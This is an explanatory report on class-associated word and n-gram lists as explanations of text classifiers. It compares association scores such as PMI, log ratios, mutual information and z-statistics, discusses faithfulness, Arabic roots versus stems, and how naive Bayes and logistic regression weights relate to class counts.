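# Lists of class-associated words and n-grams as explanations of text classifiers

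## What a class word list is, and what it may describe

A class word list is a table of the words most strongly associated with each category a text classifier can assign. Researchers and auditors use these lists to explain classifiers, for example by showing which words distinguish fake articles from genuine ones, or favourable reviews from hostile ones. The lists are easy to make and read. Researchers calculate them in several quite different ways, some of which don't involve the classifier at all.

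A text classifier is a program, such as a spam filter, that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes. Many classifiers are supervised, meaning that a developer builds them from training data, a collection of texts already marked with the correct class, or label. The developer then measures how often the classifier gives the right label on a test set, a batch of labelled texts kept out of training.

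A feature is any property of a text that someone counts or feeds to a model. In this report, it is usually the presence of a word or an n-gram, which is a run of n adjacent words or characters. A single word is a unigram, and a run of two words is a bigram. The bigram "not good" keeps a meaning that separate counts of "not" and "good" lose.

For Arabic and Hebrew, developers sometimes count roots, the consonant cores that related words share. The Arabic words *kitab* (book), *maktab* (office) and *katib* (writer) all contain k-t-b, so a count by root treats them as one item instead of three. *Arabic Language Text Classification Using Dependency Syntax-Based Feature Selection* (2014) includes a table of how roots are distributed across the classes of a news collection. In it, 161 roots occur only in the Religion class. Another 235 occur in both Religion and Culture but in no other class, 132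 of them more often in Religion and 103 more often in Culture.

A short English example comes from NLTK's *Learning to Classify Text*, a textbook chapter that accompanies a Python toolkit for language processing. The texts are film reviews with the label positive or negative. The features record whether a review contains each of the 2,000 most frequent words in the collection. A naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that combines the frequencies of single words in each class, got 81 of 100 test reviews right, and its five "most informative features" were these:

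| Word | Class it goes with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| outstanding | positive | 11.1 to 1 |
| seagal | negative | 7.7 to 1 |
| wonderfully | positive | 6.8 to 1 |
| damon | positive | 5.9 to 1 |
| wasted | negative | 5.8 to 1 |

The ratio means that the proportion of positive training reviews containing "outstanding" is about eleven times the proportion of negative ones. Most people could have guessed three of the five words. The other two are actors' surnames, which are on the list because of the films the reviewers happened to be writing about. These names can also change from run to run. According to exercise notes from the University of Pittsburgh, Matt Damon may be missing from a reader's own list because the program shuffles the reviews at random before splitting them into training and test sets.

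A table like this is a global explanation, which describes how the classifier behaves over many texts. A local explanation describes why the classifier made one prediction, such as calling a particular review negative.

### Three lists that look alike

A training-label list needs only the training texts and their labels. Someone sorts the texts by label, counts the features in each group, and ranks the features by an association score, which measures how strongly a feature goes with a class. The list can be made before any model is trained, and it is the same for every model trained on those texts.

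Making a predicted-label list requires a set of texts and the model's prediction for each one, but no human labels. The counting works as before, except that the texts are now grouped by whether the model classified them as positive or negative.

A model-derived list ranks features by the model's weights, by attribution scores (numbers that divide a prediction among the words of a text), or by how much the output changes when someone edits a text. Using the weights requires access to the model's internals, but testing edits only requires querying it. The Python package nlpguard produces a model-derived list. According to its *Explainer API Documentation*, it aggregates the importance of each token (the unit into which a program cuts text, usually a word or part of one) across individual predictions into an overall score, so its global list summarizes many local explanations.

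The film-review table belongs under two of these headings. A naive Bayes model consists of word frequencies by class, so a list of its parameters also summarizes the labelled training texts. Most current classifiers are neural networks, whose parameters are not word counts, so a list derived from the training labels may differ from one derived from the model.

Many people now classify texts without training a model, by asking a large language model, for example, whether a review is positive or negative and taking its reply as the class. There may then be no labelled training set for the task, and without one there can be no training-label list. Someone could collect a few hundred labelled reviews and count words by label, but the result would describe those reviews, which the model didn't learn from. That leaves the predicted-label list and the model-derived list. If a company offers the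 model only through an interface that returns text, the weights are also unavailable, and a model-derived list has to come from editing texts and recording how the answers change.

### One function, two printouts

Two open-source Python packages show how easily the lists can be swapped. Marcel Robeer published text_explainability in 2021, and it now provides the explanation functions of a larger toolkit, Explabox. Robeer, Bron and colleagues write in *Explabox* (2025) that the toolkit grew out of the auditing needs of the Netherlands National Police. Explabox accepts any classifier callable from Python, so it should also work with a short function that sends texts to a language model and returns the class.

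Explabox's `token_frequency` function groups texts by class and returns the most frequent tokens in each group. It uses the class that the model predicted if `explain_model` is `True` and the label in the dataset if it is `False`. By default, it uses the test set and the predicted labels, converts everything to lower case, removes three articles, and returns 25 tokens per class. The reference page gives the articles as "a", "an" and "the" in the description, but as the Dutch "de", "het" and "een" in the function's signature. Because the function ranks by plain frequency and removes so few words, "and", "I" and "it" should appear near the top for every class on English reviews. A related function, `token_information`, ranks tokens by how well they separate the classes.

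Explabox's *Example Usage* tutorial reverses both defaults. Its example is a classifier that sorts patients' drug reviews into negative, neutral and positive, and it calls `token_frequency` on the training set with `explain_model=False`. The tutorial's reason is that the data a model trained on can account for much of its behaviour. That is often true, but the count does not test it. The tutorial treats the model as a black box, and the call would print the same words for a different model. In the introductory example for text_explainability, the line that explains a single prediction takes the model as an input, while the line that counts tokens takes only a dataset and its labels.

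Either way, the user gets words and counts under the name of each class. The Explabox documentation uses "global" both for explanations of the whole dataset and for explanations of the model's behaviour on it, so a reader cannot use that term to tell the printouts apart. The stored result can keep the arguments of the call, which do distinguish them, so anyone who shares such a list should include those arguments.

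If "headache" ranks high under "negative" in both printouts, the tutorial's version means that patients who gave a drug a low rating often wrote about headaches. The default version means that reviews mentioning headaches were common among those the model classified as negative, regardless of the patients' ratings. A user can also combine the settings differently. For instance, a list made with true labels on the test set describes texts that the model neither trained on nor classified.

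A training-label list can be a good explanation of the data-generating process, meaning whatever produced the texts and their labels, even if it does not explain the model. *Statistics and explainability* (2024) separates these two kinds of explanation for black-box models. It recommends understanding the process first, since this makes it possible to see where the model differs from it. Some researchers treat an explanation of the data as the ground truth for an explanation of the model, a position that the paper does not fully endorse. The reservation is justified because a model can miss a pattern in its training data, or pick up one of several patterns that would have served equally well.

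### Why predictions are not enough

A predicted-label list does depend on the model, but it is easy to overestimate how much it adds to a true-label list. If the same texts are grouped first by true label and then by predicted label, those the model classifies correctly stay in the same class, so the two lists can differ only because of the model's errors. With the film-review classifier, 81 of the 100 test reviews would stay and 19 would move. With a classifier that made no errors on the test set, the lists would be identical.

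A more serious difficulty is that counting words by predicted label cannot distinguish a word the classifier uses from one that often appears alongside it. In an invented example, a classifier calls a review negative if it contains "wasted" and positive otherwise. Of 1,000 reviews, 100 contain "wasted". Forty mention Steven Seagal, and 30 of those also contain "wasted". Seagal's name therefore appears in 30 of the 100 reviews labelled negative (30%) and 10 of the 900 labelled positive (about 1%). By the ratio used in the film-review table, his name scores 27 to 1, which places it high on the negative list. Yet deleting it from all 40 reviews would not change any prediction, because the classifier uses only "wasted".

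*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction, and a plausible explanation as one that convinces people. An explanation can be either without being the other. In the film-review table, "wonderfully" is plausible and "seagal" is not, but the naive Bayes model uses both, so removing the actor's name to make the table look more sensible would make it less faithful. The opposite mistake, treating a plausible list as faithful, is probably more common. A reader might see "outstanding" and "wasted" on a training-label list for a neural network and conclude that the network relies on those words, but the list would look just as reasonable if it didn't.

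For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve any human judgement. People who could recognise a faithful explanation by looking at it would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also object to tests that rely on the correct labels, because those labels show what the model should predict, and an explanation should also explain wrong predictions.

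*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats utility, or whether an explanation helps someone achieve a goal, as a third, separate quality. Jacovi and Goldberg use a fictional system to show that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. The system highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the answers with the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have no connection with how the model reached its answer.

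Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly and compare a list with it, so researchers use indirect tests. One working assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found in the literature is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. A predicted-label list always passes this test, because it depends only on the texts and the predictions. I think this is more a reason to doubt the test than to trust the list.

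If the same 100 reviews in the invented example also contained "boring", a classifier that checked only for "boring" would produce the same list, even though it used a different word.

Erasure is a more direct test. The researcher deletes the words that an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the prediction changes. In the invented case, deleting "wasted" flips all 100 negative predictions and deleting "Seagal" flips none, a difference the counts did not show. But Sun points out that deletions can remove useful context and leave the model with inputs unlike those it normally handles, so a changed prediction may partly reflect the damage to the text. Different indirect tests can also produce different results across tasks and models, and Sun regards measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

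Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find some input on which it fails, and 25 words per class drastically simplify most classifiers. They propose asking whether a method is faithful enough to be useful for a given model and task, or for a given region of the input space. A word list might describe a classifier accurately on short, blunt film reviews and poorly on ironic ones.

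## How the lists are computed from class counts

The formulas are the same for training-label lists and predicted-label lists, because they do not depend on whether people or a model assigned the texts to the classes.

A program that makes such a list splits each text into words or n-grams, counts how many texts in each class contain each one, and turns the counts into a score. It then filters out some of them, ranks the rest, and keeps perhaps the top 25. Different choices in these steps can put quite different words at the top.

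### From texts to counts

English text can be split into words very simply. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) removed the punctuation from SNLI and split the text at the spaces, which gave a vocabulary of about 28,000 words. SNLI is a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral).

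The program can then count either texts or tokens. If one positive review uses "zombie" 40 times, counting tokens adds 40 to the word's positive total, while counting texts adds one. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024), which looks for words that ChatGPT favours when it edits human writing, counts documents because the aim is to measure how widely people use a word. Gardner and colleagues counted every appearance separately. That probably matters little for single sentences, but it would matter more for long reviews, because the usual statistical tests would wrongly treat one reviewer's 40 repetitions as 40 separate pieces of evidence.

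In an invented example with 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative film reviews, "the" appears in 950 reviews of each class, "film" in 600 positive and 500 negative, "superb" in 60 and 4, and "Kubrickian" in 2 and 0.

### One set of counts, several rankings

The simplest score is raw frequency, the number of texts in the class that contain the word. It ranks "the" first for both classes. Removing articles such as "the" still leaves other common words that don't help distinguish the classes. *Frequency-based feature selection* (2008), a textbook section, gives the example of the days of the week, which are common in every category of newswire text.

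Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often a word and a class occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI = log₂ [ p(word, class) / ( p(word) × p(class) ) ]

PMI is the logarithm of the proportion of the word's texts that belong to the class divided by the proportion of all texts that do. Of the 1,100 reviews with "film", 54.5% are positive, compared with 50% of all reviews, which gives a PMI of 0.13. Both reviews with "Kubrickian" are positive, so the word gets 1.00, the highest value possible when the two classes are the same size. Any misspelling that occurs once, in a positive review, also gets 1.00. Gardner and colleagues point out that PMI on balanced classes ranks words only by the proportion of their texts that fall in the class, regardless of how many texts contain them.

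The smoothed log ratio is the logarithm of a word's frequency in one class divided by its frequency in the other, after adding a small constant to each count. With classes of equal size and a constant of one, "superb" scores ln(61/5), or 2.50, and "Kubrickian" scores ln(3/1), or 1.10. Without the constant, the score for "Kubrickian" would require dividing by zero. Apart from the smoothing, this is the logarithm of the ratio in the NLTK film-review table, and it is closely related to the weight a naive Bayes model gives a word. The logarithm makes the scale symmetrical, so a word with the counts for "superb" reversed would score −2.50.

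Some researchers use odds instead of proportions, dividing the number of texts that contain the word by the number that don't. This hardly changes the score of a rare word, but it raises "film" from 0.18 to 0.41. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* calculates its ratio this way, adding one to the number of texts with the word and one to the total. A word that appeared in every text would still have infinite odds. Adding two to the total instead would prevent this.

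The size of the constant can greatly affect the ranking, though most methods sections give it little space. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) added 100 to the raw counts before calculating PMI, to bring out the words that discriminate most strongly between classes. Adding 100 to each count in the review example gives "Kubrickian" counts of 102 and 100. Its PMI falls from 1.00 to 0.01, below "superb" (0.28) and "film" (0.11).

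Mutual information, which is a different score from PMI despite its name, measures how much knowing whether a word is present reduces uncertainty about the class. For each of the four combinations of word present or absent and text inside or outside the class, the calculation multiplies the proportion of texts that fit it by the logarithm PMI would give. It then adds the four results. A word that occurs in only two of the 2,000 reviews can't reduce the overall uncertainty by much, so "Kubrickian" gets 0.0010 bits, compared with 0.0218 for "superb".

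Mutual information doesn't show which class a word favors. In a two-class problem, "superb" has the same score for both classes, so the program has to check the counts to decide which class's list it belongs in. The values also tend to look tiny. The textbook section *Mutual information* gives the example of the word "export" and the class "poultry" in 801,948 news articles. "Export" appears in 49 of the 190 poultry articles and in 27,652 of the rest, or about 26% against 3%. The mutual information is still only 0.00011 bits, because poultry articles are so rare that there is hardly any uncertainty about the class to reduce.

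The z-statistic measures how surprising the counts would be if the word had nothing to do with the class:

z = (p − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

Here n is the number of texts with the word, p is the proportion of them in the class, and p₀ is the proportion expected by chance, which is 0.5 for two balanced classes and one third for the three classes of SNLI. When p₀ is 0.5, the formula reduces to the difference between the numbers of texts with the word in the two classes, divided by the square root of their sum. For "superb", this gives 56 / 8 = 7.0.

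| Word | Positive / negative texts | Raw count | PMI | Add-one log ratio | Mutual information | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 950 / 950 | 950 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| film | 600 / 500 | 600 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.0073 | 3.0 |
| superb | 60 / 4 | 60 | 0.91 | 2.50 | 0.0218 | 7.0 |
| Kubrickian | 2 / 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.0010 | 1.4 |

The five scores rank the four words in four different orders. Raw count puts "the" first and "Kubrickian" last, and PMI does the reverse. The log ratio puts "superb" first and "Kubrickian" second, while mutual information and z both put "superb" first and "film" second. Two published lists may therefore differ only because they use different formulas.

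The same thing happens with real data. Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by smoothed PMI, and their top five for the entailment class of SNLI were "outdoors", "least", "instrument", "outside" and "animal". Gardner and colleagues ranked words by z-statistic and found "there" first and "near" fifth for the same class. Their top two words for the neutral class were "for" and "to". These are very common words that are only slightly unevenly distributed across the classes, and a reader would hardly notice them in a PMI ranking.

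The chi-square statistic, which is closely related to z, compares all four observed counts with the counts expected if word and class were independent. *Chi-square feature selection*, from the same textbook, calculates it for "export" and "poultry". About 6.6 poultry articles would be expected to contain "export" by chance, but 49 do. The statistic is 284, far above the 10.83 needed for significance at the 0.001 level. The mutual information between the two is only about a ten-thousandth of a bit, so a very weak association can still be almost impossible to explain by chance.

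Chi-square is nearly the square of z for rare words but larger for common ones, because it also uses the texts that lack the word. In the review example, "film" has a chi-square of 20.2 and a squared z of 9.1.

### Stop lists, frequency floors and priors

*Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) used several scores to rank word stems from the same set of US Senate speeches about abortion, given in 1999 and 2000. The classes were Democrats and Republicans. Some of the listed words have odd endings because they are stems.

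Subtracting one party's raw counts from the other's made "the", "of" and "and" look Republican, because Republicans had spoken more on the subject. Subtracting proportions corrected for that, but "to" still dominated the Democratic list. Ratios instead favored rare words. The odds of a Republican using "April" were 7.4 times those of a Democrat, compared with 5.4 times for forms of "baby", which seems more informative. When Monroe and colleagues gave infinite weight to words that only one party had used, the top Democratic stem was "bankruptci".

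That stem was connected to abortion because Charles Schumer, a Democratic senator, had proposed an amendment to stop protesters at abortion clinics from using bankruptcy to avoid fines. But nobody could have worked this out from the list, and few people would call it central to the disagreement.

Analysts often remove common words with a stop list, a fixed set of words such as "the" and "of" that are assumed to carry no meaning. Monroe and colleagues argue that this misdiagnoses the problem. Function words rank high in a comparison of proportions because frequent words have the largest differences by chance. In a debate about abortion, a stop list would delete "her", which is almost certainly political, and move up "Senate", which is just common. In film reviews, a stop list that included "not" would remove the most obvious sign of negation.

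The usual remedy for rare words is a minimum frequency. *ThaiTrees* (2026) compares Thai texts from four domains by log odds ratio. To stop rare words from dominating the ranking, it keeps only words that occur at least 10,000 times both in the domain and in the other three combined. This excludes a word used 50,000 times in one domain and 9,000 times elsewhere, although it might be highly distinctive. A minimum also doesn't remove the bias toward rarer words among those that remain. Monroe and colleagues expect the most extreme scores to go to words that only just qualify, whether the minimum is 10 uses or 100.

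Their own solution is a log-odds ratio with an informative prior. The prior consists of imaginary counts, added to both classes in proportion to how common each word is in general. A word then needs a good deal of real evidence before its score moves far from zero. With a and b as the word's counts in the two classes, N₁ and N₂ as the class totals, α as the imaginary count for the word and A as the total size of the prior, the score is:

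δ = ln [ (a + α) / (N₁ + A − a − α) ] − ln [ (b + α) / (N₂ + A − b − α) ]

The next step is to divide δ by its standard error, which measures how much δ would vary by chance. For a rare word, the standard error is roughly the square root of 1/(a + α) + 1/(b + α). For a common word, the sum under the square root must also include the reciprocals of the two denominators in the formula for δ.

Monroe and colleagues counted every use of a word, but the formula also works with counts of the texts that contain it. In the review example, suppose the prior is equivalent to 500 extra reviews in each class, with every word appearing at its overall rate. The prior then adds 275 to each class's count for "film", 16 for "superb" and 0.5 for "Kubrickian". Before the scores are divided by their standard errors, "Kubrickian" still has the highest at 1.61, followed by "superb" at 1.37 and "film" at 0.27.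 After the division, "superb" has the highest at 5.4, followed by "film" at 3.7 and "Kubrickian" at 1.0.

Dividing by the standard error accounts for most of the change in the score of "Kubrickian". The prior mainly affects common words. Without it, "film" would score 4.5 and "superb" 5.3. The same happened with the Senate speeches. Dividing by the standard error raised words about the baby in the Republican ranking and words about women and their right to choose in the Democratic one, but "the", "of" and "be" still ranked too high. A prior based on Senate speech about all topics moved those words out of the Republican top 20 and brought in "aliv", "infant" and "brutal".

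The method is still in use. *X-Blocks* (2026), for instance, uses it to find words typical of particular driving situations in explanations for automated vehicles. It takes the prior from word frequencies in the whole collection.

Monroe and colleagues judged the rankings partly by whether the words made sense to someone who knew the debate. That is reasonable for describing politicians, but for a classifier it would test plausibility rather than faithfulness. They also rejected trained classifiers as a way of finding partisan words, because a senator's party does not depend on the words the senator uses. Since a text classifier's output does depend on the words, their argument for scoring words from class counts applies only to describing speakers and does not support using the same scores to describe a classifier.

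### How large a score has to be

A ranking always has a top 25, even if the classes don't differ. When someone uses a ranking to choose inputs for a classifier, they can use accuracy to decide how many words to keep. In the news experiment reported in *Mutual information*, a naive Bayes model that recorded only the presence of words did best with ten words, and one that also counted repetitions did best with 100. A list printed as an explanation has no equivalent check. The textbook's list for the class UK has words such as "london" and "british" at the top, and words including "peripherals" and "tonight" at the bottom.

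One option is to print only the words whose scores are too large to be due to chance. For a single word, a z of 2.3 is enough at the 0.01 level. But if 28,000 words unrelated to the class were tested, about 280 would pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. Dividing 0.01 by 28,000 gives about 0.00000036, which requires a z of about 5. "Superb" passes with 7.0. "Film" fails with 3.0, although it would have passed at the 0.01 level if it had been chosen in advance and been the only word tested.

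The threshold also works as a minimum frequency. If all of a word's texts are in one of two balanced classes, its z is the square root of the number of texts, so it needs about 25 texts to reach 5. "Kubrickian" appears in only two reviews, so it can't pass. Its z of 1.4 overstates the evidence, because the formula relies on an approximation that holds only for large n. The exact probability that two reviews would both be positive by chance is one in four.

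Another option is a prior that gives most words a score of exactly zero. Monroe and colleagues used a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at "no difference". On abortion, a few stems dominated the result, such as "kill", "babi" and "procedur" for Republicans and "women", "decis" and "famili" for Democrats. On speeches congratulating sports teams, where they expected no party difference, almost no stems had nonzero scores. The length of such a list therefore gives some information, unlike the length of a fixed top 25, but it also depends on a setting that the analyst chooses.

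Significance depends on both the amount of data and the strength of the association. Gardner and colleagues show this with a simple model of biased data collection. Suppose a word is equally common in positive and negative texts, but the collector discards a fraction r of the negative texts that contain it. For every positive text with the word, 1 − r negative ones remain, so the positive share of texts with the word is 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.1, the share is 0.526.

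With 1,000 texts that contain the word, a share of 0.526 gives a z of about 1.7, below the threshold of 5. At the same share, z reaches 5 at about 9,000 texts and about 17 at 100,000. The bias is the same throughout, and collecting more texts in the same way would not reduce it. Gardner and colleagues also tested a random sample of SNLI that was 24% of the full size, and far fewer words passed the threshold than in the full set. The number of "significant" words therefore depends partly on the size of the collection, so a longer list does not by itself show that one dataset is more biased than another.

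With 100,000 texts, a share of 50.8% would pass. That is good evidence of a real imbalance, but a classifier would gain very little by using that word alone, which is a reason to print the counts next to the score. Gururangan and colleagues give the proportion of each class's training texts that contain each listed word. For the contradiction class in SNLI, these proportions ranged from 0.1% to 3.2% for the top five words, so even an accurate list of strong associations didn't apply to most of the texts. "Superb" has the highest z in the review list, but 94% of the positive reviews don't contain it.

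### How the choice of unit changes the list

Longer n-grams keep more of the context than single words do, but they spread the evidence over more entries. If the 64 reviews with "superb" divide evenly among four bigrams, such as "superb cast" and "superb script", each bigram has counts of 15 and 1 and a z of 3.5. None of the bigrams passes the threshold of 5, although "superb" alone does. There are also more bigrams than words to test, which raises the threshold to about 5.6 for a million bigrams.

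Each of these scores is computed for one unit at a time, so overlapping units such as "superb script" and "a superb script" may take two places on a list even though they are one piece of evidence.

The same character n-gram can occur in unrelated words. A program that counts trigrams adds together the "erb" in "superb", "herb" and "verbal". *Rational Kernels for Arabic Stemming and Text Classification* (2015) compared sequences of two, three and four characters on 1,526 Arabic documents in six categories and got the best results with three. Its explanation is that more than 80% of Arabic words come from three-letter roots. This can only be part of the explanation, because the letters of a root are often not adjacent. In the usual transliteration of Arabic spelling, the letters "ktb" are adjacent in *mktb* (office) but not in *ktāb* (book) or *kātb* (author).

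Counting by root combines the counts of all words that share a root. Suppose an Arabic collection has 1,000 texts about culture and 1,000 about business. *Kitāb* (book) occurs in 40 culture texts and 5 business texts, *maktab* (office) occurs in 5 culture texts and 40 business texts, and no text contains both words. *Kitāb* has a z of 5.2 toward culture and *maktab* has a z of 5.2 toward business, so both just pass the threshold. Their shared root, k-t-b, occurs in 45 texts of each class, so its z is 0 and it doesn't make the list. A list computed by root therefore omits both words, although a classifier that received whole words could use them to tell the classes apart.

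Merging word forms can also reveal an association. *Building and Aligning Comparable Corpora* (Saad, Langlois and Smaïli, 2025) gives an example with four words from the root s-f-r (to travel). Two mean "the travellers", in different grammatical cases, and the others mean "he will travel" and "she travelled". Light stemming, which removes prefixes and suffixes but leaves the inside of the word alone, reduces the four words to two stems, while rooting reduces them to one root.

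If each of the four words occurred in 16 texts about tourism and 4 about other subjects, and no text contained more than one of them, each word would have a z of 2.7, each of the two stems 3.8, and the root 5.4. Only the list of roots would show that tourism texts contain many words about travelling. According to Saad and colleagues, light stemming generally works better than rooting for Arabic text classification. This may be partly because it keeps apart words like "book" and "office" in the earlier example.

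*Arabic Language Text Classification Using Dependency Syntax-Based Feature Selection*, the source of the table of roots by news category, compared roots with light stems on the same 6,000 articles. Light stems usually gave better results. But when the program kept only one word per sentence, chosen for being frequent there and rare elsewhere, roots did better, with an F-measure (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 57.9 against 48.8. With so little text, the benefit of merging related words presumably outweighs the loss of distinctions between them.

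Of the 3,689 roots in that collection, 1,441 occurred in all six classes and 658 in only one. Some of the 658 may be specific to a subject, but others may just be rare, like "Kubrickian", or may be mistakes. In one example sentence, the software assigned an Arabic root to the word for "batteries", which is foreign and doesn't have one. A reader who sees only the root can't tell which words it came from, so the list should give the most common ones beside it.

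In *Why Current XAI Is Not Enough for Arabic NLP*, a survey of work on explaining Arabic language models, Lamsiyah and Mitkov (2026) argue that preparing the text can change what is being explained. Arabic attaches many small words to their neighbours, so a single written word can mean "and he will give you". Writers also usually omit short-vowel marks. If the software separates or deletes attached words or vowel marks, or standardizes the spelling, the units on the list are no longer the words in the text. They may not be the model's units either, because many current models divide words into fragments that match neither roots nor stems.

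The survey's argument is based on how the methods work and on a review of published studies. It doesn't measure how often a list would change, but the root examples suggest that the changes can be large. Lamsiyah and Mitkov recommend that researchers report how they prepared the text and how the units shown to readers relate to the ones the model uses. For a list of roots, this would mean saying whether the classifier received roots. If it received whole words, k-t-b summarizes several inputs that the model could treat quite differently.

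Even a well-chosen unit has to be legible. Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, drew standard explanation charts for classifiers of hateful and offensive language in Arabic, Hebrew, Persian and Urdu, and used text-recognition software to read back 200 labels per language. The scores behind the charts were correct, but the default settings printed letters in the wrong order and, in the Arabic-based scripts, failed to join them. This led to character error rates between 0.82 and 0.98. A person might still be able to read some of the labels, and a 2026 update to the plotting library fixed the default output for Arabic and Persian.

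## When counts determine the model's weights, and when they do not

A naive Bayes classifier gets its weights directly from class counts, so a word list can reproduce them exactly. In the multinomial version, which counts every use of a word, the classifier chooses the class c with the largest value of:

P(c) × P(w₁|c) × P(w₂|c) × … × P(wₙ|c)

Here P(c) is the proportion of training texts in class c, w₁ to wₙ are the words of the new text, and P(w|c) is the share of all words in class c that are w. Multiplying the shares assumes that words occur independently of each other within a class. This assumption is naive because an article containing "Hong" will probably also contain "Kong".

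If a word never occurred in a class, its share would be zero, and so would the whole product. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, prevent this by adding one to every count:

P(w|c) = (count of w in c + 1) / (total words in c + V)

V is the number of different words in the training set. With two classes, only the ratio of the two products matters, and its logarithm is a sum:

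score = ln [P(+) / P(−)] + ln [P(w₁|+) / P(w₁|−)] + … + ln [P(wₙ|+) / P(wₙ|−)]

The classifier labels the text positive if the score is above zero. Each occurrence of a word adds that word's weight, the log ratio of its two smoothed shares, to the score. A list ranked by this ratio, with the same smoothing constant, therefore shows the model's exact weights. It omits only the first term of the score, which depends on the class sizes.

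Jurafsky and Martin train such a model on five phrases from film reviews. The three negative phrases have 14 words and the two positive ones have nine, with 20 different words overall. "Fun" occurs once, in a positive phrase, so its share is 2/29 in the positive class and 1/34 in the negative class, and its weight is 0.85. "Predictable" and "no" each occur once, in negative phrases, and each has a weight of −0.53. For the test phrase "predictable with no fun", the model ignores "with", which is not in the training phrases, and adds −0.41 for the class sizes. The total is −0.62, so the model classifies the phrase as negative.

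In this model, "the" has the largest positive weight (1.26) and "and" has the largest negative weight (−0.94). With so little data, "the" comes first because one positive phrase happens to use it twice. A list with these words at the top is faithful to the model, even if it looks silly, and removing them as stop words would hide the two largest weights.

A list ranked by raw frequency is not faithful even here. "Very" occurs once in each class, so it ties with "fun" on the positive list, although its weight is only 0.16. The same problem appears in the larger review example. If a model counts each word once per review and the two classes have the same total number of words, its weights are the add-one log ratios in the earlier table. "The" then has a weight of 0, although it ranks first by raw frequency.

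The z-statistic also gets the order wrong, ranking "film" above "Kubrickian" even though the model gives "Kubrickian" six times the weight (1.10 versus 0.18). The z-statistic discounts "Kubrickian" because two reviews are very weak evidence about a word, but the model's weights include no such discount. Correcting for weak evidence can therefore make the list describe the reviews more accurately but the model less accurately.

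With three or more classes, the model compares each pair of classes using a separate log ratio for each word. A list that compares one class with all the others combined doesn't show any of these ratios exactly.

McCallum and Nigam, in *A Comparison of Event Models for Naive Bayes Text Classification*, also describe a Bernoulli version, which records only whether each word is present. It includes a factor for every word in the vocabulary, even words the text doesn't contain. In the review example, the presence of "film" adds 0.18 to the score and its absence subtracts 0.22, while the presence of "superb" adds 2.50 and its absence subtracts 0.06. A list of only the figures for presence would understate the importance of "film". The NLTK film-review classifier works in much the same way, since its features record absence as well as presence.

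### Words that always occur together

Logistic regression also adds up word weights and a constant, then converts the total into a probability. But it learns all the weights jointly, which keeps correlated features from being counted twice (O'Connor, 2020, *Logistic Regression Classifiers*). A word's weight therefore depends on the other words in the training texts as well as on its own counts.

Suppose a collection has 1,000 business articles and 1,000 film articles. "Hong" and "Kong" appear together in 60 business articles and 4 film articles, and neither appears without the other, so every association score is the same for both words. Under the same conditions as before, naive Bayes gives each word a weight of 2.50 toward business. Their combined weight of 5.0 corresponds to odds of about 150 to 1, but the ratio in the training articles is 15 to 1. A logistic regression with only these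 two features would get the odds right, with a combined weight of about 2.8.

The training articles don't determine how to divide the 2.8 between the two words, because giving 1.4 to each, or all of it to either one, produces the same output for every training article. The division usually depends on the penalty that developers add to discourage large weights. A penalty on the squares of the weights favors an even split, because two weights of 1.4 have a smaller sum of squares than one of 2.8. A penalty on their absolute values, known as the lasso, is the same for all of these divisions, so the result can depend on details of the training software. In practice, the lasso tends to pick a few features from a correlated group, according to *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020). The elastic net, which combines the two penalties, spreads the weight among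 them.

The division of weight between "Hong" and "Kong" matters when a text contains only one of them. In a new article about *King Kong*, for example, "Kong" has no effect on the prediction if the model has all the weight on "Hong". If all the weight is on "Kong", the model gives odds of 15 to 1 in favor of business, the same as if both words were present. With an even split, the odds are about 4 to 1. The training-label list is the same for all three models, with "Hong" and "Kong" tied.

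### A balanced word with a negative weight

A word can also matter to a model without being associated with either class. Suppose some reviewers quote adverts that call a film great, and 400 reviews have these counts:

| Words in the review | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Model's score | Probability of positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 100 | 0 | 4 | 98% |
| great, advert | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50% |
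| neither | 0 | 100 | −4 | 2% |

"Advert" appears in 100 reviews of each class, so its PMI, mutual information and z are all zero. If the reviews are all the same length, a multinomial naive Bayes model gives it a weight of zero too. The scores in the table come from a linear model with a constant of −4, a weight of 8 for "great" and a weight of −4 for "advert". Without the negative weight, the model would give the same probability to both groups of reviews containing "great", even though "great" is very strong evidence when it appears alone and useless when "advert" is also present.

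In this example, the weight improves the probabilities but not the accuracy, because no model that uses only these two words can classify more than 300 of the 400 reviews correctly. In other cases, the weight improves both.

Statisticians call a feature like "advert" a suppressor variable. *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon* gives the classical definition of a suppressor as a variable that is uncorrelated with the outcome but improves the fit of a regression when added. Suppressors are a known problem in brain research, where scientists train linear classifiers on signals from many sensors and may take a large weight as a sign that the sensor picked up the activity they were looking for.

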